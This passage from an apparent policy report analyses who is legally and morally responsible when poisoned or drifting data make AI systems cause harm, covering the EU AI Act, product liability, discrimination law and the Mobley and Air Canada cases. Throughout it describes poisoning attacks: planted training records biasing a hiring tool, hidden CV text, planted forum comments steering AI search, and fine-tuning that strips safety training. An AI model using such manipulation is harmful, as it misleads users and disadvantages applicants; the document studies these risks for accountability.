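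After a takeover, the original company is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The 2026 amendments specify that cooperation includes supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. They also make breaches of these duties punishable by fines. But the duty to cooperate does not apply if the original company clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a chatbot's terms of use could therefore leave the employer with a provider's duties but without the documents needed to fulfil them.

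Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and the companies that supply it with models, tools, services, components or processes. The agreement must specify the information and help the developer needs to comply. The article does not list datasets among these supplies, so the data supplier in the hiring case could argue that the rule does not cover it. The developer could reply that a dataset is a component, or that collecting it is a service.

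### What the deployer must watch

*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, sets out the duties of the deployer, here the employer. The employer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must also ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Input data are what the finished system receives, here the applications, so this duty does not cover the poisoned training records.

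The employer could still discover the problem by monitoring. Anyone who counted the shortlist by sex would see the gap between 50% and 30%, which is about four standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. But Article 26 requires monitoring "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't include comparing groups, the employer might follow them and still miss the bias.

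If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the tool. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An investigator who wants to rerun the 400 applications after a year may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the logs. The employer must tell staff and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace, and must tell applicants that such a system is helping to decide about them.

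### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires the developer of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. These include deaths, serious damage and, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An illegally discriminatory shortlist could therefore qualify even if nobody was physically harmed. The definition, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance, covers incidents to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so the shortlist is not excluded because the employer took the final decision.

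The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these time limits:

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after the developer or deployer becomes aware |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The developer must report sooner if it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It does not need to know whether the data were poisoned, and it can send an incomplete report first. A tool that disadvantaged women in several EU countries might count as a widespread infringement, which must be reported within two days. It is harder to say when a company becomes "aware" of a statistical bias. A single complaint from a rejected applicant is very weak evidence, but an analysis of 400 applications may be conclusive.

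The developer must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects the evidence that the tests of causation depend on. A developer that retrained the tool immediately and overwrote the old weights would destroy the version investigators need to rerun. It could avoid this by keeping a copy and taking the tool out of service.

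### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because the standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. As of December 2026 the dates are:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4a on sensitive data | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 73 on serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
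| Articles 10, 15, 25 and 26, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The date for Article 73 comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* and follows from the article being outside the postponed chapter. But Article 73 binds only developers of high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed. So the developer of the hiring tool probably has no enforceable reporting duty before December 2027.

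The Act also exempts some older systems. If the developer put the hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems apply only if the tool's design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendments do not say whether replacing the poisoned data and retraining the model counts as a significant change. If it does, repairing the tool would bring it under the high-risk rules, which would give a private employer a reason to leave it unrepaired.

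Fines under the Act go to public authorities and do not compensate applicants. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault and causation in compensation claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. People who suffer harm must therefore rely on other laws. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

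### Software as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The directive now treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, but it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

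A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider several matters that bear directly on poisoning and drift:

- reasonably foreseeable use of the product, which can include misuse
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after release
- safety requirements, including those for cybersecurity
- the time at which the product left the manufacturer's control

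A developer who hosts a model or sends out updates keeps control of the product for much longer than a kettle manufacturer, whose control ends when the kettle leaves the factory. The developer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, stresses this point for small software firms.

Suppose an attacker poisons the training data of a hospital's sepsis model, and a patient suffers brain damage because the model gives no warning. Under Article 13 of the Directive, the attacker's contribution to the injury does not reduce what the developer, as manufacturer, owes the patient. The developer can try to recover the money from the attacker, but it bears the risk that the attacker is never found or has no money. A court may reduce the payment if the patient's own fault contributed to the injury.

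The patient would still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. The Directive lets courts order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and courts must presume a defect if the company fails to comply. They must also presume one if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. These rules matter for models whose failures outsiders can't trace. The developer could argue in its defence that no scientific knowledge available at the time would have revealed the defect. This defence might cover a well-hidden backdoor, but it would be harder to make if the developer had skipped known checks.

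### Why most biased outputs fall outside the Directive

None of this is likely to help the women in the hiring case. The Directive compensates death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used it only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally at all. A rejected applicant has instead lost an interview and perhaps a salary. The introductory paragraphs of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024) state that discrimination, privacy infringements and pure economic loss (lost money that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property) do not by themselves trigger liability under the Directive. People may still claim for them under other laws.

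The words "by themselves" still allow a claim in limited cases. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression after the tool rejected her could claim for a recognised injury, and her lost earnings might then count as a consequence of it. She would still have to show that a discriminatory ranking makes a product unsafe, which is harder to argue than it would be for a sepsis model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents that handle money. The company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

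A directive also takes effect mainly through national laws. Januschewsky reports that Austria had not put a government bill before its parliament by 4 December 2026. An injured person in a country that missed the deadline generally can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company, and might have to use the older law or sue the state for being late.

### Discrimination law in the EU

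Equality law gives the rejected women a more direct claim, mainly against the employer. EU law prohibits *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. This applies even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. The employer would have difficulty justifying the poisoned tool, because the planted records trained it to reject women for reasons unrelated to the job.

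Being blameless would not protect the employer either. In *Draehmpaehl v Urania* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may not make compensation for sex discrimination in hiring depend on the employer's fault. The court allowed a cap of three months' salary for applicants who would not have got the job even without discrimination, and Germany has such a cap. At €3,000 a month, the employer in the example could owe up to €9,000 to each of the 140 rejected women, or €1.26 million in total, although the poisoning deprived women of only about two jobs.

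Few of them would know they had a claim, because each applicant sees only her own rejection and not the figures for everyone else. In *Meister v Speech Design* (2012), the same court held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a judge may take into account an employer's complete refusal to disclose information. Once the facts suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none.

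The EU's general privacy law may also make the developer responsible. It bars companies from making significant decisions about people by purely automated means unless an exception applies. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes such a decision when it calculates a score and a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a developer that ran the hiring tool for its customers would be making automated decisions if employers nearly always followed its ranking. Applicants could then seek compensation from the developer, including for distress.

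### Negligence in the United States

US law has no general equivalent of the AI Act, and claims for accidental harm rest largely on state law. To win a claim for *negligence*, a person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

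B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking the origin of the purchased hiring records costs $20,000, and that skipping the check creates a 2% chance of a $2 million loss. P × L is then $40,000, and a reasonable developer would pay for the check. In practice nobody knows P for data poisoning, so the parties would argue about whether published attacks should have put the developer on notice.

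A developer can't necessarily avoid liability by arguing that the poisoner's crime was the real cause of the harm. US courts once accepted this kind of defence more readily. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of case law by the American Law Institute, rejects it where the likelihood of the crime is one of the dangers that made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the entrance to a building unlocked can't avoid liability merely because a burglar walked in. A developer who failed to check for poisoned data is in a similar position if poisoning was foreseeable.

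The closest established cases concern stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), criminals had taken the personal details of about 62,000 employees of a medical centre and used some of those details to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer had a duty to take reasonable care of the data it had collected, and that the duty remained despite the criminals' involvement. But the employer had required its staff to hand over the data, whereas a developer has no such relationship with applicants it never meets.

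The court in *Dittman* also allowed the employees to claim for purely financial losses. Many other states restrict such claims under the *economic loss rule*. In those states, a rejected applicant could prove that the developer was careless and still recover nothing for her lost salary, because she suffered no injury or property damage. Negligence, like European product liability, therefore fits the sepsis model much better than the hiring tool.

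Product liability law in most states also requires manufacturers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse. Since applicants are known to hide text in their CVs, the developer of a screening tool could hardly argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. If it sold the tool as a way to avoid reading applications, it could not be sure that employers would follow an instruction to review every ranking by hand. Applicants who sued over their rankings would still need to show a kind of loss that the law compensates.

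### Disparate impact and Mobley v. Workday

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows discrimination claims without physical injury or even intent. Applicants can sue over *disparate impact*, where an employment practice disproportionately excludes one group. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but applicants can still win if they identify a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The employer in the example would struggle on both points, since the planted falsehoods have nothing to do with the job and a version of the tool without them would be a less discriminatory alternative.

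Applicants who prove disparate impact under Title VII can recover lost pay, but not the compensation for distress or punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. When nobody can tell which applicants would have been hired, courts sometimes calculate the group's total loss and divide it among the members. Two lost jobs at $60,000 for one year come to $120,000, or about $857 for each of the 140 rejected women. Few people would sue alone for that amount, so such cases usually depend on group actions.

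*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the developer can be liable as well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in California.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, but she allowed disparate-impact claims to go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers delegate rejecting applicants to software, its supplier takes part in the decision, unlike the maker of a spreadsheet. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide action for applicants aged 40 and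 over, and in July she extended it to people whom Workday's HiredScore features had processed. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. The age claim also faces a legal obstacle. Federal appeals courts held in 2016 and 2019 that the age discrimination statute does not let outside applicants sue over disparate impact, although those decisions do not bind courts in California. The women in the hiring case would avoid this obstacle because Title VII covers applicants. They would still have to persuade a court that the developer was the employer's agent, and *Mobley* did not involve poisoning.

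The federal government has become less active in such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, supported Mobley's theory in 2024, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not change the statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

### State and city rules

Several states and one large city have passed rules that bear on a hiring tool:

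| Place | Since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | July 2023 (enforcement) | An independent bias audit within the year before use, and notice to candidates |
| California | October 2025 | State discrimination law expressly covers automated decisions, and employers must keep related records for four years |
| Illinois | January 2026 | No use of AI in hiring that has a discriminatory effect, and notice that the employer uses it |
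| Texas | January 2026 | No AI built or used with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and disparate impact alone does not prove intent |

Under these rules, using the same tool could be illegal in Illinois but raise no issue under the Texas AI statute, because neither the developer nor the employer intended the bias. The attacker intended it but may be impossible to find. Title VII applies in both states.

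New York's audit would show the ratio of 0.6 if the auditor used data from the poisoned version. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the figure and keep using the system, though applicants could then use the figure as evidence. California's rules treat testing for bias as relevant to a claim or a defence, so having tested can help an employer. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it in 2025, before any of its duties took effect.

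### Answering for the chatbot's words

A deployer can also owe compensation when its AI misinforms a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline did not give such refunds after travel. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that he should have read it.

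In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

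The tribunal decides small claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Its reasoning is still useful because the tribunal never had to establish why the chatbot was wrong. Outdated data, a planted page or an invented answer could each have produced the same sentence. The cause would matter more if a skilled attacker had defeated the airline's sensible precautions, since this kind of claim requires a lack of reasonable care. Under discrimination law, an employer could still be liable in that situation.

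### How contracts move the loss

The party that pays the injured person does not always bear the final cost. Software contracts commonly disclaim any promise of accuracy, make the customer responsible for obeying employment law, and limit the developer's liability to a year's fees. If the employer in the example pays applicants $120,000 and its annual fee is $30,000, it could recover at most $30,000 from the developer under such a limit and would bear the other $90,000 itself. The contract might also require the employer to cover claims that applicants bring against the developer, an obligation called an *indemnity*.

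The employer could negotiate better terms, such as a warranty that the developer knows where its training data came from, or an indemnity from the developer to the employer instead of the reverse. The developer would want similar promises from the data supplier. Small companies seldom have the bargaining power to get such promises, and a promise from a supplier with no assets is worth little.

Terms of use can also leave individual customers with losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes its clients bear the losses that its AI agent causes. Consumer law limits some such terms, but a business that accepts them may have no protection.

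Contracts have less effect on people who never signed them. A rejected applicant can sue the employer regardless of the software licence, although an online application form may require her to accept arbitration or give up group claims. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Companies in the supply chain may still divide the cost among themselves, and the maker of a larger product can agree not to recover money from a small firm that supplied its software.

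Under US discrimination law, it is uncertain how much of this liability an employer can shift to others. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer who pays for a breach of Title VII has no federal right to make others contribute. An employer without a good contract may therefore have to bear the whole loss. Even a good contract may not shift all of it. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a property owner pass all its liability for inaccessible buildings on to its architect, because owners might then care less about complying. That case concerned disability and housing law, but a developer could use the same argument against an employer's claim for full reimbursement.

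### What each party in the hiring case would owe

If all the facts came out after December 2027, and the tool was new enough for the AI Act to apply, the position would be roughly this:

| Party | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Compensation for deliberate harm, and possibly criminal penalties | The same |
| Data supplier | Whatever its contract with the developer promises | The same |
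| Developer | Careful data checks, protection against poisoning and an incident report, with fines for breaches. Possibly compensation under privacy law | Lost pay, if it acted as the employer's agent |
| Employer | Monitoring, suspension and notice of the problem, plus compensation for indirect discrimination | Lost pay for disparate impact, plus any state or city duties |

Applicants are not liable, but they have to notice the problem and bring the claim. In both places the employer is the easiest party to hold liable, although it had the least chance of finding the planted records.

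No court appears to have ruled on a hiring tool that an outsider biased by poisoning its data, so several entries in the table are predictions. In the United States, an appeals court could reject the agency theory in *Mobley*, which would leave the applicants with little more than a weak negligence claim against the developer. Even if the theory survives, the developer might argue that an agent is liable only for the work it was hired to do, which did not include applying an attacker's preferences. This argument looks weak, because disparate impact concerns the effect of a practice, regardless of who intended it.

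European courts have yet to decide whether a dataset can be a component of a product. If it can, the supplier of poisoned medical records might be liable to an injured patient as a manufacturer, alongside the developer. The Directive's definition of a component includes intangible items, which favours the patient. But under its introductory paragraphs, information is not a product, and a supplier would argue that records of past patients are information.

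The law also hasn't settled who must prove that poisoned data caused the harm. An applicant can make a case against the employer with only the figures for men and women. But an employer seeking its money back from the developer, or a developer seeking it from the supplier, may have to prove that the planted records caused the gap, rather than ordinary bias in the rest of the data. A convincing test would mean retraining the tool several times without those records. Neither the employer nor the supplier could do that without the developer's cooperation, so a contract that guarantees access to the data and the old model may be worth more to them than a higher limit on damages.

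## How responsibility ought to be divided

Holding the employer liable in the hiring case is practical, since applicants know who rejected them and an employer can usually pay damages. But the employer may not deserve the blame, and someone else may be better able to prevent the same thing from happening again.

### Cause, blame and prevention

A person is *causally responsible* for a harm if their conduct helped to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of *moral responsibility*, or blame, share: the person contributed to the outcome, could know what might follow, and acted freely. *Legal responsibility* is whatever a court can impose. It can be wider than blame, as when an employer owes compensation without fault, or narrower. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example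 of a guest who carelessly breaks a vase. The guest deserves blame but has not committed criminal damage, which requires at least recklessness.

The same article distinguishes having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it. If somebody drives into a parked car, its owner can demand an explanation at once. A driver who explains that he swerved to avoid a child has answered for the damage and is not to blame, but one who swerved to avoid a snail probably is. In the hiring case, the supplier, the developer and the employer all owe the women an explanation, though a good explanation may clear some of them of blame.

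Responsibility can also concern the future. A hospital's new safety officer has a duty to deal with an outdated sepsis model, even though somebody else installed it and she did nothing wrong.

### Why the developer should answer

The case against the developer rests on these premises:

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a risk they can't inspect should answer for it.
2. The developer chose the training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect.
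3. The developer can test the model once on behalf of every customer. If a bias test costs $50,000 and 500 employers use the tool, that is $100 each.

The developer should therefore answer when bad data cause harm.

A developer could object that it can't know about poisoned data disguised as ordinary data. The political theorist Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, rejects a similar excuse from executives. He argues that they can be responsible without foreseeing a particular subordinate's mistake, because some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. After years of published attacks, data poisoning is such a pattern. This argument justifies blaming a developer that bought hiring records without asking where they came from, but not one whose careful checks missed well-disguised poisoned data.

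### Why the deployer should answer

The developer built a ranking tool, but the employer chose to use it on these applicants. The employer also sees who gets an interview, which the developer may never learn, and can stop using the tool the same day. If people should answer for harm they could have noticed and stopped, the employer should answer for a shortlist that keeps disadvantaging women.

Many deployers, however, can't judge the systems they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes US judges who relied on risk scores for sentencing without fully understanding how a proprietary algorithm calculated them. Small deployers also have too few cases to detect bias reliably. With 20 men and 20 women instead of 200 of each, the gap on the employer's shortlist would be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

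People can count a model's outcomes without understanding its weights. Ten small employers that sent their counts to the developer could together supply as much evidence as one large employer. A deployer that can neither check a tool nor get anyone else to check it can decline to use it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Guido Calabresi, an American judge and legal scholar, set blame aside in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. According to *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (Posner, 2005), Calabresi saw the main function of accident law as reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A party that has to pay for accidents will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The loss should therefore fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

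Suppose that the hiring tool would cause $100,000 of harm a year without precautions, and that the following measures are available:

| Precaution | Cost | Harm that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer checks the data's origin (prevents 80%) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Employer compares men and women (prevents 60%) | $5,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 |
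| Both | $25,000 | $8,000 | $33,000 |

The last row assumes that the employer's comparison catches 60% of what the developer misses. If only one party can act, it should be the developer, but the total is lowest when both do. A rule that makes the developer pay for everything gives the employer no reason to spend its $5,000. The developer could fix this by paying the employer to make the comparison, which would prevent $12,000 of harm.

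In *Neologisms Revisited*, Calabresi (2005) calls a party in this position the "best briber". He lists four approaches: penalties, liability for fault, charging the cheapest cost avoider, and putting the loss on the best briber. He writes that all four could minimise costs in theory, and that only evidence can show which works best in a given field. Posner criticises him for having dismissed liability for fault without such evidence, and cites studies in which liability for negligence reduced accidents.

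For data poisoning, the test Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed has one advantage over Learned Hand's formula, because the court doesn't have to estimate the probability of an attack, which nobody knows. The court decides only who was best placed to weigh the risk against the cost of precautions and act on the result.

In *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, Coleman (2005) objects that this approach replaces wrongs with costs. On his view, people owe each other duties of care, and anyone who causes harm by breaching one owes the victim repair. The cheapest cost avoider may not have wronged the victim, may not be a party to the case, and could even be the victim. For example, if applicants could avoid the tool for a few dollars by applying elsewhere, a calculation based only on costs might leave them with the loss.

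Calabresi admits his book treated justice inadequately, but says he always meant other goals to limit what the law may do to cut costs. Someone defending his approach can therefore use the cost comparison to decide who should take precautions or buy insurance, while still holding whoever wronged the victim responsible for repairing the harm.

### Whether an attacker takes the blame from everyone else

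The outsider in the hiring case wanted women to lose interviews. The others merely gave that person an opportunity, at worst through carelessness. On one view, a free and deliberate act breaks the connection between carelessness and harm, so only the attacker is to blame. A Cato Institute article on product liability describes a similar, older legal rule. A customer could recover damages when a Coke bottle exploded in his hand, but not if a third party had made the bottle dangerous by shaking it.

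This argument fails when the careless party had a duty to guard against the attack. A developer that should have checked its data for tampering can't put all the blame on the attacker, just as a landlord who leaves an entrance unlocked can't put it all on the intruder.

Intending harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so an attacker deserves more blame than a careless developer. But the developer is still to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount that one person can use up. Posner gives the example of a crash that either a sober driver or sound tyres would have prevented, where the victim would naturally sue both the driver and the tyre manufacturer. A careful developer escapes blame because it was careful, whether the bad records came from an attack or an accident.

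### Many hands

Thompson calls the difficulty of assigning responsibility within large organisations the *problem of many hands*. People deserve blame only for what they contributed. When many people contribute, each contribution may be small and harmless without the others, so nobody seems answerable for the whole harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability. A modern AI system can involve even more people, many of them in different companies.

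Thompson objects that a vague description of the harm hides the people responsible. Perhaps nobody caused "the bias", but somebody approved the purchase of hiring records without asking for their source. He criticises the official report on the 11 September 2001 attacks for phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who failed to share it.

He concedes that the harm can still exceed the sum of the individual faults. He proposes appointing named overseers who must monitor the organisation and correct its structure, and who will answer for it if they do not. For the hiring tool, one person at the developer could be responsible for where the data come from, and one at the employer for comparing outcomes. This wouldn't settle who was to blame for the first incident, but it would make responsibility for a second much easier to judge.

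### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues from the technology itself:

1. People are responsible only for what they can sufficiently control.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control exactly what a machine will do if it keeps learning while in use.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

One of his examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The programmers did their work correctly, and nobody set the lift to leave him waiting.

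One objection is that the maker controlled the decision to sell a learning lift and may know how often such lifts fail. Matthias partly accepts the first point in a footnote, saying that a maker might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers. But he replies that a failure rate is no guarantee against errors, and that there may have been no safer system to sell.

The responsibility gap looks narrower for most of today's models than for Matthias's lift. Their weights are fixed between updates, so a developer can test the same version that customers use. A gap remains when a well-tested and honestly described model makes an error nobody could have expected, because the victim has lost something and nobody is to blame. Matthias notes that societies already spread some losses of this kind through insurance and taxes.

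### Three kinds of user

An applicant who hides invented skills in a CV knows what the text is for and chooses to use it. If an honest rival loses an interview as a result, the applicant is to blame.

Other users supply bad data innocently. People who clicked thumbs-up on flattering answers helped to cause the faulty GPT-4o update, but they couldn't have known how much weight OpenAI would give to their clicks. Each was rating one answer, and OpenAI decided to train on the ratings. Similarly, a nurse who mistypes a diagnosis may have been careless with one record, but she isn't responsible for every prediction of a model that later learns from it.

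A person harmed by the output, such as the rejected applicant, usually had no control over the system and did not know about the fault. She should not have to bear the loss just because she did not complain sooner. One person can be in more than one of these positions. A user who innocently clicked to reward flattering answers in the spring may have received bad advice from the updated model, and those clicks are no reason to dismiss the user's complaint.

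### When misuse is a defence

Developers sometimes blame an incident on user misuse, which can be fair. Matthias argues that an operating manual transfers control of a machine to its operator by specifying what the machine will do. By the same reasoning, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A developer that foresaw the misuse, however, knew enough to be blamed. Whether it can still defend itself by pointing to the misuse depends on what it could reasonably have done and on who is complaining. A campaigner who rewords a question until a chatbot endorses a falsehood can't complain of being misled. But the developer can't use this defence against someone the falsehood defames, because that person didn't misuse the chatbot.

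Responsibility should also depend on how much work prevention takes and how much it limits the product. A screening tool's developer can easily compare the text in a CV file with an image of the page. If it expected hidden text but omitted this check, that foresight makes it more responsible when an honest applicant loses out. A developer would have a better defence if the only effective precaution made its product useless to nearly everybody, for example if a medical chatbot had to refuse every question about doses.

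### Three hard cases

Planting a forum comment for a research agent takes almost no effort. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a web article containing a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their hot-dog-eating ability. Leading chatbots were repeating it within a day. Triedman, one of the Cornell researchers who tested planted comments, explains in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that even a short snippet can be particularly convincing if it closely resembles the user's question.

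Whoever plants such a comment is to blame, but may be impossible to find. A moderator could delete it in seconds, but would have to read all the other comments to catch every one like it. Most moderators are volunteers, and they gain nothing from the agent. The agent's developer profits from the pages it reads, and could make it disclose that a recommendation comes from one anonymous comment. The developer should therefore have the main duty to prevent the harm. It is reasonable to expect users to check a source before they take a medicine, but less so before they book a table.

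The second case is an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and change them. If a company adds a slant and republishes the model, it becomes a developer too and should be held responsible for the slant. The original developer can't undo the change or recall the copies. A deployer can often find out which developer introduced a fault by giving the original and modified models the same inputs.

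The original developer is still responsible for the decision to publish the model. Halloran and Bhatt's tests showed that a small number of malicious examples can undo much of a model's safety training. A developer that knows this can foresee that somebody will remove the model's safeguards, even if it can't foresee who. It should weigh that risk before release, because it can do little afterwards.

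In the third case, a developer warns a hospital that its sepsis model is drifting, and the hospital ignores the warning. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* gives the close parallel of a driver whose steering fails. He could not have avoided the crash at that moment, but he is to blame if he neglected to service the car. The hospital is likewise to blame, provided that the warning specified what to measure and when to stop using the model. A line in the manual saying that results may vary would not be enough. If the developer hosts the model and could switch it off, it also keeps some control and should act to protect patients.

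### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison data to protest against AI. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that r/poison, a Reddit group created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. In one coordinated action, people posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for some time DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated it. This was probably retrieval poisoning, since the supposed death was too recent to be in the training data. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the wider movement also aims to put bad material into the training data of future models to make them less useful.

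In 2023, University of Chicago researchers developed two tools for artists. Glaze alters a picture slightly to make its style harder for AI to copy, and Nightshade alters it to spoil it as training data. According to a study cited in *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), such tools give artists a false sense of security. Resizing a picture can be enough to defeat the protection, and a copier can try many methods against the one the artist chose.

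Wilkowski also discusses an article in *The Conversation* that defends poisoning as civil disobedience in the tradition of strikes and boycotts, and compares it to Rosa Parks's refusal in 1955 to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. On this view, people may resist because AI companies took their work without consent. The argument is strongest for artists who alter their own pictures. They have no duty to provide clean training data, human viewers see almost the same picture, and a developer can avoid the damage by not using the picture.

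The argument is weaker for false news, because it harms bystanders. Somebody who asked DuckDuckGo whether the president was dead had not taken any artist's work. Parks also acted openly, whereas poison works best when the developer doesn't recognise it. Wilkowski doubts that such attacks achieve much, since companies repair the damage and carry on.

A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the group because its content is clearly satire. The satire is clear to people who read the original posts, one of which said that Trump had expected the vice president's bite to give him superpowers. But DuckDuckGo's summary read only "Donald Trump died, June 7, 2026, from rabies". People who post such jokes to fool an AI system know that its users may never see the joke, so satire is a poor excuse for misleading them. DuckDuckGo should also be held responsible for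 presenting absurd forum posts as fact.

Whether such a protest is legitimate therefore depends mostly on who bears the harm. Altered artwork is the easiest case to defend, false medical advice would be the hardest, and the rabies story falls between them. Robbie Ford of Monash University told AdNews that brands do much the same as poison groups when they try to influence AI answers. This similarity is a reason to judge protesters and marketers by the same standard, but it doesn't excuse either for planting falsehoods.

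### Where the principles conflict

| Case | Most to blame | Best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted forum comment | The person who posted it | The agent's developer |
| Slant added to an open-weight model | The company that added it | The deployer, by testing both versions |
| Drift after a clear warning | The hospital | The hospital |
| False report of a death | The people who posted it | The search company |
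| Altered artwork taken without permission | The developer that took it | The same developer |

The principles agree when the party at fault is also the one who can most easily prevent the harm, but they conflict when that party is hard to find or deter. Blaming the attacker while making the developer responsible for preventing a repeat resolves much of this conflict.

It is harder to decide who should pay when everyone except an untraceable attacker took reasonable care. If the developer owed only reasonable care, the victim has no claim against it under Coleman's principle, but the developer could still have to pay under Calabresi's. For a serious injury, making the developer pay seems fairer, because it profits from the risk and can insure against it.

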